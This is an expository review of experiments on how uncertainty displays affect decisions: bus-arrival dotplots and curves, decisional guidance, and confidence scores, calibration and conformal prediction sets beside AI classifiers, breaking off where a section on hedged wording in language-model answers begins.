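The students did two tasks. In one, they chose a home to rent from 20 properties and scored a point for each of ten desired features it had, such as a fireplace or covered parking. In the other, they predicted the water level in a bucket after a bolt was moved from a floating toy boat to the bottom of the bucket. Their answers scored from 1 to 5 depending on how close they were to being correct.

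| Task | Any order | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Home to rent (out of 10) | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Water level (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Students who could move through the information in any order made significantly better decisions in both tasks. In the housing task, they could compare homes by picking a feature to see which homes had it, or by picking a home to see its features. Because both groups could change what was displayed, the experiment did not test whether switching is better than a fixed display. The results suggest that a system with several views should link directly to each one instead of making people page through them.

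### Guiding the choice

Designers can offer several formats and help users choose among them. Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, examines when and how designers should provide decisional guidance, which helps users choose among a system's functions or displays. Silver distinguishes suggestive guidance, which recommends what to do, from informative guidance, which gives users relevant facts and lets them decide. Next to a sales report, a suggestive message might be "Use the graph for this question". An informative one might explain that graphs make trends easier to see and tables give exact values.

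Parkes (2010), in *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, explains Silver's argument that all systems guide people in some way, whether or not their designers intend it. A system is therefore not neutral just because its designers left guidance out. If a report opens with a graph and the table is behind a button, many readers will use the graph. The checkbox experiment suggests how strong this effect could be, since most participants left the display unchanged.

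The better kind of guidance seems to depend on the task. In *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance*, Montazemi, Wang and colleagues (1996) tested both kinds in two experiments with a total of 282 people. In the simpler task, people did better with suggestive guidance than with informative guidance. In the more complex task, informative guidance was best, and people with suggestive guidance did no better than those with only pencil and paper. The tasks involved working out what a problem consisted of, so the results may not apply to choosing a display.

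Parkes found suggestive guidance helpful even on a task meant to challenge beginners. 122 people with little or no experience of insolvency decided whether to close a struggling business or keep it trading. A program asked them questions about the case and then made a recommendation. With suggestive guidance, it also proposed answers to some of the intermediate questions, based on what the person had already entered. This led to better recommendations, and people who accepted them made better decisions. But there was only one case, and the experts who set the standard all said to close the business. As in Elting and colleagues' clinical trial experiment, anything that pushed people towards that answer would have looked like better judgment.

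Mahoney, Roush and Bandy (2003), in *An Investigation Of The Effects Of Decisional Guidance And Cognitive Ability*, tested guidance on choosing a display. People answered questions about uncertain data faster and more accurately when the display matched the type of question, as the theory of cognitive fit predicts. When the system offered both the matching and the non-matching display, people who were good at picking out details from their surroundings (field independent) were more accurate than the rest, but the two groups did not differ significantly when it offered only the matching display. Guidance may therefore mainly help people who would have trouble choosing a display themselves.

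Restricting the choice has a drawback, though. Wilson and Zigurs found in 1999, according to Parkes, that users welcome guidance as long as it doesn't limit how they can use the system. Designers could compromise by opening with the display that fits the task and keeping the others one click away. People who never touch the controls would then get a suitable view, and people who want an exact figure or a second look could still switch. This only works when the designer knows the task in advance, and researchers would need to compare it with both a fixed display and free choice.

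Because a display can steer people's choices, it also matters whose interests it serves. In an experiment reported in *Using Information Display Characteristics to Provide Decision Guidance in a Choice Task*, people chose between options without knowing how likely each outcome was. Those using tables more often picked an option that was clearly inferior to another when the tables gave each option's midpoint and variability instead of its minimum and maximum. A company may reasonably use such effects to get employees to follow its policies. Using them is harder to justify when the presenter's financial interests differ from the audience's, as when a firm presents its own results to investors.

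## Bus arrival forecasts shown as text, intervals, curves and dots

A forecast covers a range of possible outcomes, and the designer has to decide how much of that range to show. Bus apps typically show only one predicted time, such as "10 min", even if the bus could easily come in 7 minutes or in 15.

The rider has to decide when to leave. Arriving early means standing at the stop, and arriving late can mean a long wait for the next bus. The right balance depends on the trip, because missing the bus matters more before a job interview than before lunch with friends. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals in Seattle and several other places. One of the main reasons riders opened the app was to work out when to start walking to the stop. Some of their worst experiences came from trusting a predicted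 delay, staying at home and missing a bus that came on time.

### One forecast in six formats

Kay and colleagues designed a display for phone screens called a quantile dotplot. Here is one for an invented forecast:

```
           ●
        ●  ●  ●  ●
        ●  ●  ●  ●  ●
  ●  ●  ●  ●  ●  ●  ●  ●  ●     ●
  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17   minutes from now
```

Each of the 20 dots stands for a 5% chance. Software divides the forecast into 20 equally likely slices and places one dot for each. Placing dots at random would also work on average, but the same forecast would look different every time. A rider who reaches the stop between minutes 8 and 9 arrives after two dots have passed, and has a 10% chance of having missed the bus. A minute later, five dots have passed and the risk is 25%. After another minute, nine have passed and it is 45%.

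The same forecast could also take these forms:

| Format | What the rider sees | How to find the arrival time with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single time | "10 min" | Impossible |
| Text | "90% chance that the bus comes in 9 minutes or later" | Read it, if the text happens to give the right percentage |
| Interval | A thick bar from 10 to 12 minutes for the middle half of the possible times, and a thin line from about 7 to 17 for 95% of them | Guess a point on the thin line |
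| Density curve | A smooth hill that is highest at 10 minutes | Judge where a tenth of the hill's area lies to the left |
| Cumulative curve | A line for the chance of still catching the bus, which falls from 100% to 0% | Find where the line reaches 90% |
| Quantile dotplot | The 20 dots above | Count two dots from the left |

The curves show the whole forecast and the dots show nearly all of it, while the text and intervals leave much of it out. Comparing a dotplot with a single arrival time therefore tests the effect of extra information as well as that of format.

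### How precisely riders read the displays

Kay and colleagues tested four displays on 541 people, 90% of whom already used OneBusAway. Each person saw a density curve, a plot with 20 dots, a plot with 100 dots, and a row of 50 thin stripes that were closer together at times when the bus was more likely to arrive. Participants used a slider to answer questions such as how likely the bus was to arrive within 10 minutes.

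People slightly overestimated the chances with every display, but their answers varied more with some displays than with others. For a true chance of 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density curve or 100 dots, and 16 with the stripes. Kay and colleagues think 20 dots worked best because people can recognise a group of up to about four objects without counting. Few people will count 100 dots, so participants probably judged those by area, as they would a curve.

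An improvement of two points is small, and a rider might never notice it. The effect on confidence may matter more. People were most confident with the 20 dots (81 out of 100, against 73 for the next-highest display), and this was the only display where more confident answers tended to be more accurate. The link was weak, but it contrasts with Tang and colleagues' investment task, where a graph raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy.

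Riders rated the look of the density curve 66 out of 100 and that of the 20 dots 43, although they found the two about equally easy to use. This is a preference-performance gap, but a designer who chose the more attractive curve would lose little precision. A minority of riders wanted no uncertainty information. Five feared that it would make them responsible for a wrong decision, whereas now they could "just blame the app".

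### Forty decisions for money

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tests whether better reading leads to better decisions. The researchers paid 408 online participants to catch simulated buses, each using one of ten displays for up to 40 decisions. The displays were a single time, an interval, a density curve, a density curve with an interval, a cumulative curve, dotplots with 20 or 50 dots, and three texts that gave the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving.

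Participants earned coins, which were converted to a bonus of roughly $1 to $2.50. In one of three scenarios, they were watching television at home before taking a bus to brunch. They earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come and what they had earned.

These payoffs reward caution. A rider who stays home one minute longer and still catches the bus gains 22 coins, 8 from the television and 14 from the shorter wait. A rider who misses it spends about half an hour more at the stop and half an hour less at brunch, and loses about 840 coins. An extra minute at home is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the risk of missing the bus by less than about 2.6 percentage points, or about half a dot on a 20-dot plot.

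Fernandes and colleagues excluded luck by scoring each choice on its average earnings across the bus's possible arrival times, as a percentage of the best choice's average earnings.

By the last decision, people who saw 50 dots scored 97% on average, about 5 points more than people who saw a single time, and were more consistent. People who saw the cumulative curve did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had found such curves unfamiliar to the public. People in that earlier work had particular trouble finding the average on them, which a rider doesn't need. The curve in this experiment directly showed the chance of still catching the bus, so it is a good example of cognitive fit.

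People did almost as well with the 60% and 99% texts as with the 20 dots, but with the 85% text they did about as badly as with the single time. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people read both 85% and 99% as "high chance". With these payoffs that would be a serious mistake, because someone who follows the 85% text takes a 15% risk of missing the bus. The 60% text may have sounded risky enough to make people leave earlier than the time it gave. A text that suits one trip can therefore be wrong for another, whereas a rider with dots can count a different number of them for each trip.

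People also improved with practice when they used the dotplots or the cumulative curve. Their average scores rose by about 5 points over the 40 decisions and became more consistent. Scores hardly changed with the single time or the 85% text. Feedback may not help riders much if their display doesn't show what to do differently next time.

### Comparison with an ideal rider

As a baseline for judging the 97% score, Wu and colleagues calculated what an ideal rider with no display would earn by always waiting the same well-chosen number of minutes before going to the stop.

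| Scenario | Coins per trip without looking | Coins per trip with perfect use of the forecast | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 1,079 | 1,172 | 92.1% |
| Festival | 768 | 852 | 90.1% |
| Museum | 1,850 | 1,919 | 96.4% |

Even the best possible display could therefore add only about 4 to 10 percentage points. The participants also had little reason to study the forecasts, because using them perfectly over all 40 decisions would have raised a person's expected pay by 4 to 28 cents.

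But the percentages also understate the benefit. Most of the coins in the brunch scenario come from time spent at brunch, up to 90 minutes, and a rider gets most of that time even without a good display. The 93 coins that a perfect reader gains equal six to seven minutes of waiting at the stop on every trip, which a daily commuter would notice. The 5-point advantage of the 50 dots is also large compared with the average of about 7 points available. If both sets of calculations are right, the dots gave people more than half of the possible benefit, and the single time gave them almost none.

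The two analyses disagree about which display was best. Fernandes and colleagues ranked the displays by the last decision, with all scenarios combined. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the decisions and treated each scenario separately. In their analysis, the 60% text ranked first in two scenarios, and the 85% text, which had looked so poor before, ranked first in the third. The 50 dots ranked fourth, fourth and eighth out of ten.

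Wu and colleagues analyzed all decisions instead of only the last one, but this can't explain the whole reversal, because the 50-dot display had ranked first from the start in the original analysis. They also used a different statistical model and could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs. Their payoffs were within 100 coins of the originals, but perfect use of the forecast was worth only 69 to 93 coins, so the discrepancy could be as large as the effect they were measuring. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for any particular ranking of the displays.

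The re-analysis also gives reason to doubt that the single time did badly because it left out information. Every forecast in the experiment had a different predicted time, so an ideal rider who knew the full set could work out the whole forecast from the single time. For such a rider, the single time was as useful as the dots, and the texts lost at most about 7% of the forecast's value. But real riders don't know the full set, and two buses that are both "10 minutes away" can have very different spreads of possible arrival times.

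### Reading the forecast and using it

Wu and colleagues then divided the participants' losses by cause. A rider who always reaches the stop three minutes too late, but goes earlier or later as the forecast changes, has understood the display and could fix the problem by leaving three minutes earlier. Another rider who goes at the same time whatever the forecast has learned nothing from it. Wu and colleagues corrected for consistent errors like the first rider's and estimated how much information each display had conveyed.

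The answer was more than 60% of the forecast's value in every case except the festival scenario with a single arrival time shown, where it was 47%. Most of the loss came from people failing to turn the information into a good choice. People shown intervals had the most trouble with this, and people shown cumulative curves had the least.

This suggests that riders need help weighing the risk more than they need to see it more clearly. An app could recommend when to leave, but it would have to account for how much the rider minds being late. Riders might also stop following its advice. Kay and colleagues describe research by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best choice, perhaps because the advice sometimes led people to salt when no frost came, which made them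 distrust it.

Kay and colleagues prototyped another solution, a slider that lets riders set how much risk they will accept and adjusts the displayed time to match. This would be more useful than most user controls, because the designer can't know how much risk each rider will accept. However, Kay and colleagues did not test the slider, and most people in Mosca and colleagues' experiment ignored the controls they were given.

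### Shortcuts

People can also make mistakes by using a shortcut that works for one question but fails for another. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, found this in the fantasy sports experiment mentioned at the start. Their 622 participants saw a team's likely scores with and without a new player, displayed as intervals, density curves, 20-dot plots or animations that showed possible results one after another.

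Participants' estimates of how often the player would raise the team's score were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density curves, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with intervals. But density curves seemed to lead to the least biased decisions about whether to pay for the player, as long as the average wasn't marked on them.

Afterwards, 442 participants described how they had used the charts. About 62% mentioned only the distance between the two sets of scores, and 8% mentioned comparing that distance with the spread of the scores. Ignoring the spread can be a serious mistake. If a player adds 5 points on average, the team will do better with the player 84% of the time when the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 5, but only 63% of the time when it is 15.

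On the charts with widely spread scores, the two sets were further apart, and participants were too willing to pay whichever display they saw. Paying was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of winning above 81.5%, but on average participants were as likely to pay as not when it raised the chance to about 72%.

Another common method, reported by 36% of people, was to judge how much of the distribution lay above the winning score. This is the right way to decide whether to pay, because only winning earned money, but it gives the wrong answer to the estimation question, which was about beating the team's other score. A person could therefore read the chart well and decide well but still give a poor estimate.

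Wu and colleagues' re-analysis of this experiment supports that explanation. Participants' decisions earned close to the best possible amount, while decisions based on their stated estimates would have earned much less. Correcting the consistent errors in those estimates recovered much of the loss, so people had taken in the information but struggled to express it in the form the question required. They also had less reason to estimate carefully, because Kale and colleagues paid them for good decisions but not for good estimates. At least part of the gap between how well people read the displays and how well they decided may therefore come from how the researchers measured reading.

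*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) compared judgments with decisions more directly, in two experiments with preregistered analyses. The 601 participants considered four sports players, or four aid organisations in a war, along with the option of doing nothing. Each option had a cost, a possible gain and a chance of success, shown as a dotplot, a density curve or a plain bar divided in proportion to the probability. One group judged which option was best, and the other chose one.

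The first experiment, with 300 people, found no clear difference between those making decisions and those giving judgments, perhaps because many people got nearly everything right. The second experiment, with 301 people, was harder, and those making decisions were slightly more accurate. The evidence was clearest for the aid scenario and for the probability bars. People giving judgments also picked "do nothing" more often. Oral and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and they did not correct for the many comparisons they made. An earlier study by Dimara and others, about choosing houses, had found decisions less accurate than judgments.

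These results don't contradict those of Kale and colleagues, because the two teams meant different things by judgment. Kale and colleagues used the word for an estimate of a probability. Oral and colleagues had both groups weigh probabilities against costs and gains, and varied only the wording of the question. The small difference Oral and colleagues found is about whether people feel responsible for a choice, so it can't show how often people read a probability correctly but then make a poor decision.

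### Simulated and real buses

Both transit teams called for tests with real riders over longer periods. In Kay and colleagues' study, most of those who commented doubted that they could use the displays while walking to a stop. A commuter also sees the result of one or two decisions a day instead of 40 in ten minutes. Riders who see the odds might blame themselves more when they miss a bus, even if they miss fewer buses.

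Fernandes and colleagues drew each simulated arrival at random from the forecast the participant saw, so a bus with a 10% chance of coming early did come early 10% of the time. In a real app, the forecast probabilities can be wrong because the data is old or the model is poor. One OneBusAway user described a bus that stayed "9 minutes away" while other buses went past. Showing such a forecast as 20 dots would make it look more trustworthy than it is.

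A designer could add a statement of how reliable the forecast itself is. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment on this that uses charts of a forecast over time. Some charts include a line of text describing expert forecasters' confidence in the forecast as high or low, and others have no text. Participants decide whether to leave an electrical circuit on or turn it off. Earlier research on single quantities suggests that people become more cautious when they see uncertainty about the outcome together with uncertainty about the forecast itself. That could lead a bus rider to leave earlier than the dots alone would justify, which is sensible if the forecast is unreliable but otherwise wastes time.

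## Confidence scores and prediction sets beside an AI classifier's answer

An AI classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "cancer" for a photo of a mole, whereas a bus forecast covers a range of times. Designers usually show the classifier's uncertainty as a number beside its answer.

### What a confidence score means

Most classifiers give each possible answer a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The answer with the highest number becomes the prediction, and its number is the confidence score. A score of 0.8 looks like an 80% chance of being right, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this, and modern neural networks often produce scores that are too high.

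To check the scores, a developer can take cases with known answers, group them by score and count how many answers in each group are right. Here are some invented results:

| Score shown | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 1 point |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 15 points |

Of 100 answers marked 80%, about 80 should be right, and 79 were, so users can trust that score. The 95% scores are misleading, because those answers were hardly more reliable than the ones marked 80%. The average gap between score and accuracy, 6 points here, is the expected calibration error, and the largest gap is the maximum calibration error. Developers can reduce both errors by recalibrating, which replaces each raw score with one that fits the observed results, so 95% would become about 80%.

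Checking calibration requires many cases. Even if the true rate is exactly 80%, a group of 100 answers will often include as few as 75 or as many as 85 right ones. The result also applies only to new cases that resemble the tested ones. Even a calibrated score can fail to help people decide which answers to reject. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it showed "80%" beside every answer, but the score would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

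### Scores that changed trust but not accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether well-calibrated confidence scores improve decisions. They asked 72 people online to judge whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and education. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Half saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people.

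As intended, showing the scores led participants to choose the AI's prediction much more often when the score was above 80%. Without the scores, they chose it about equally often whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Showing the scores did not make participants' final predictions significantly more accurate.

The likely reason is that people and the AI found the same cases difficult. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 questions on which the AI's score is low and 100 on which it is high:

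| | AI's score about 55% | AI's score about 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 82 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 13 |
| Only the person right | 22 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 2 |

When the AI's confidence score is high, the person and the AI disagree on only 16 questions, so trusting the AI more can't change many answers. When the score is low, they disagree on 47, but the person is right on only 22 of those. Someone who sensibly distrusts the AI's low-confidence answers and keeps their own gets 52 right, while someone who always follows the AI gets 55.

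The real participants were in a similar position. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. Using the score alone, they could not have done better than always accepting the AI's answer. A score helps only if people can also tell which of their own answers are good, or if they have information the AI lacks.

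Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by telling them each individual's marital status and withholding it from the AI. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI was nearly as accurate without it (83% against 84% in tests). The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small gain in accuracy.

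### Percentages and frequencies

Psychologists have long recommended frequencies, such as "8 out of 10", over percentages, because many people find them easier to reason with. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared the two in an experiment on skin cancer screening. Their 50 participants, none of them trained in diagnosis, judged 15 photos, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Each participant saw one of four displays, illustrated here for the same photo:

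| Display | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No score | Only the AI's answer |
| Raw percentage | "AI Confidence: 82" |
| Recalibrated percentage | "AI Confidence: 72" |
| Recalibrated frequency | Of 100 samples like this, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign |

When participants disagreed with the AI, only those with the frequency display switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher. Recalibrating the percentage made no visible difference. However, the recalibration was rough because Cao and colleagues could check it on only 50 cases.

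The frequency display showed 72% confidence as 51 out of 72, which is roughly the same proportion but adds a second, lower number. By the same formula, 95% confidence would become 90 out of 95, and 60% would become 36 out of 60. Readers who looked mainly at the count of correct answers would compare 90 with 36, a much larger difference than that between 95 and 60. This could explain why they responded more strongly to the AI's confidence. A fairer test would use a simple frequency, such as "72 out of 100 answers like this are right".

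The frequency display also didn't protect people from bad advice. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 57% of cases with frequencies, 61% with recalibrated percentages, 50% with raw percentages and 44% with no score. There were only about 20 such cases per display, so chance could explain these differences.

One photo shows why using the score sensibly may not be enough. The AI classified a melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, above its average of 88%, although 86% of participants had correctly identified it as cancer. Someone who trusted the AI more when its score was high would have been especially likely to give up the right answer. Even when scores are calibrated, some high-scoring answers will be wrong, and users can't tell which ones from the score.

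Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI's help, while the AI was right on 12 of the 15 photos (80%). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* concludes that the evidence for using frequencies rather than percentages is inconclusive. The experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy can't resolve this question because it showed scores only as frequencies.

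### How a prediction set works

Instead of a single answer with a score, a classifier can give a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. The usual method is called conformal prediction. For a rate of 90%, a simple version works like this:

1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the classifier has not seen in training.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer from 1. The result is high when the classifier did badly.
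3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new case, list every answer with a probability above 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

With *n* known cases and an allowed error rate of α, the position to take in step 3 is (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. In this example, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

An animal classifier with this 15% cut-off might produce the following sets:

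| Photo | Cat | Fox | Dog | Rabbit | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | Cat |
| Distant | 70% | 18% | 8% | 4% | Cat, fox |
| Blurred | 35% | 30% | 22% | 13% | Cat, fox, dog |

A prediction set grows as the classifier becomes less certain, so a longer set indicates more doubt. A fixed list of the three most likely answers doesn't show this, because it is the same length for a clear photo as for a blurred one.

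The method works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, its result from step 2 is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the list includes the right answer. This argument fails if the new cases differ from the old ones.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. Suppose 80 of 100 photos are easy and 20 are hard. The sets contain the right answer for 78 of the easy photos and 12 of the hard ones. The overall rate is 90%, but the rate for the hard photos is 60%. A user who reads "90%" beside a long list may trust the list too much.

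Another problem, raised in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), is that theory doesn't determine the best way for a person to use a set. The set "cat, fox" could come from probabilities of 70% and 18%, or of 45% and 45%. Under the scoring rule in the first section, where a wrong acceptance loses twice what a right one earns, accepting "cat" is worthwhile at 70% but not at 45%. A user who sees only the set can't tell which case it is.

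### Sets against fixed lists and single answers

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from prediction sets varying in length. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's three most likely answers and 50 saw a prediction set. The three-answer lists and the prediction sets came from the same classifier and contained the right answer about equally often.

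| Task | Possible answers | Average set size | Gain in accuracy over lists of three, in standard deviations | Classifier's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 20 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 91% |

People were significantly more accurate with the sets in all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. When Cresswell and colleagues gave a new group longer sets from the same classifier, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were clearly faster with sets only when classifying names.

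The gain was largest when the set contained a single answer, which is what an ordinary classifier would have shown. People given three answers still had to choose between them. The experiment had no group that saw only the top answer, so it can't show that sets are better than that simpler display. In the emotion and name tasks, the classifier's top answer alone was more accurate than people with sets. Participants did not know which answer in a longer set was the most likely, because Cresswell and colleagues withheld the probabilities and the ranking to isolate the effect of set size.

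*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets against displays of confidence scores. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 photos, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter had no help, and the others saw either the top answer with its score, the ten most likely answers with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 photos with effects such as blur or snow to imitate conditions the classifier was not prepared for.

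Overall, people labelled 41% of photos correctly without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the set. These similar averages conceal large differences between kinds of photo. On distorted photos that the classifier found easy, people were right 90% of the time with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and 80% with the set, although all three displays always contained the right label. The results for distorted photos that it found hard were very different:

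| Hard distorted photos | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The top answer was wrong for nearly all of these photos, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. On the photos with longer sets, the top ten labels misled people too, since they included the right label only 20% of the time. The prediction sets included the right label 90% of the time because they were so long, but people still did no better with them than with no help. Showing no prediction may be best for such photos.

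The sets happened to keep working on the distorted photos, but the guarantee no longer applied, and the sets could have failed under a different kind of distortion. The sets also lacked the scores that the top answer and top ten included, so the displays differed in more than format. The missing scores may be one reason people did worse with the sets on easy photos.

At the end, participants said how much they would pay to use the same display again. They offered an average of $1.78 for the sets, which had earned people an extra 98 cents, and $1.84 for the top ten, which had earned an extra 88 cents. They offered about twice what each display was worth and did not offer the most for the most helpful one, although the differences between displays were small.

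### When people must choose from the set

A designer can also require people to choose from the prediction set. This seems risky, since anyone whose set lacks the right answer will be wrong. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this requirement with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about photos of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. One version allowed only answers in the set, while the other added an "Other" option that let people pick from the rest of the 16 categories.

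People were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set, in all the settings that produced competitive results. The "Other" option can help only when the set omits the right answer, and it does harm when people use it even though the set contains the right answer. The result implies that the option did more harm than good.

A higher guaranteed rate requires larger sets, which make choosing harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez wanted to find the best rate without testing each one separately, so they assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a large set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. Under this assumption, each choice provides evidence about many rates. Their data broadly fit the assumption, since people were more accurate with smaller sets unless the photo was very easy.

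People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier alone. Because the classifier was more accurate, restricting people's choices to its prediction set can prevent some of their mistakes. This restriction is less suitable for overseeing the classifier, because people can't correct its worst errors, where the right answer isn't even in the set.

### Marking doubt on a chart

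In a small second experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested whether a chart could convey uncertainty. They gave nine people bar charts showing how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had moved the AI's prediction towards a high or low income. They hoped that uncertain predictions would have no long bars, which would make people more cautious. The participants trusted the AI about equally at every level of confidence, as had people who saw no confidence score.

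Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested shaded bands that show a forecast's range of likely values. The participants were 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom planned shifts. The system is a forecaster rather than a classifier, and predicts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. Each participant saw the forecast both as a plain line and with a band, in either order. The last version added a comparison of past forecasts with what had happened.

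Staff could easily find the days when they needed to change the schedule. Their answers scored at least 0.94 with every version, where 1 means naming all the right days and no wrong ones. But when Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts, average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. A wide band means high uncertainty, but many participants looked for the band's highest or lowest point, even though a note on the screen explained how to read the width.

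Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.0 out of 7 with the plain line and 3.9 with the uncertainty band. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants often couldn't tell which days were uncertain, so they may have doubted the wrong forecasts. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?", while another suggested scheduling extra staff when the forecast of absences was uncertain. Giving users an instruction like that might be more useful than showing them the band. Rollwagen and colleagues drew the bands by hand for the study, so the results show how people read them, not how well the system estimates its uncertainty.

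Misreadings like these can also be a legal concern in Europe. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. This requirement was due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

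### Adding probabilities or an explanation to the answer

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of the information shown with it. In the first of three studies, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

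| Stage | Correct | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation added | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but not more confident, and the explanation did the reverse.

The students also saw a misleading figure for the AI's past accuracy, about 76%, which was an average for two different models. The AI was right in only 108 (52%) of the 206 trials that Cohen and colleagues analysed in detail, a count inferred from the reported percentages. The researchers had picked difficult puzzles and stopped each block after four disagreements between the student and the AI, so the trials were not typical of the AI's past work. An accuracy figure can mislead overseers in the same way if they mostly review difficult cases.

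In the second study, 100 students solved similar puzzles alone or with one of four displays of an AI's output. They were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI. Those who saw its probability for every possible answer did best and rated their display clearest, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. The probabilities came from a network trained on these puzzles, while the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model from early 2025. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every group, but one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

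In the third study, the same model, ChatGPT-5, answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The 20 students who saw its probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as the 20 who saw only its answers (48.5%). ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which answers to reject. Students who saw its written explanations did much better, at 72.5%.

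Probabilities can contain useful information that people don't fully use. After the visual puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the results of the students who had seen probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have raised these students' accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Because the rule was applied only after the experiment, it still needs to be tested on new people and puzzles. But the students had the same probabilities on their screens and could have followed such a rule themselves.

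## Hedged wording and highlighted passages in answers from language models

A classifier's score sits beside its answer, but a language model such as ChatGPT usually replies in prose, without a score. Readers have to judge how reliable the answer is from its form. A long, fluent paragraph sounds knowledgeable, while "I'm not sure, but" sounds doubtful. Here is one answer to a physics question, about two carts that collide and stick together, in five forms:

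| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | The carts have the same velocity. |
| First-person hedge | I'm not sure, but I think the carts have the same velocity. |
| Impersonal hedge | It's not clear, but it seems that the carts have the same velocity. |
| Stated percentage | The carts have the same velocity (60% confident). |
| Highlighting | The carts have the same **velocity**. (The doubtful word appears in colour.) |

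### The model's probability and its wording

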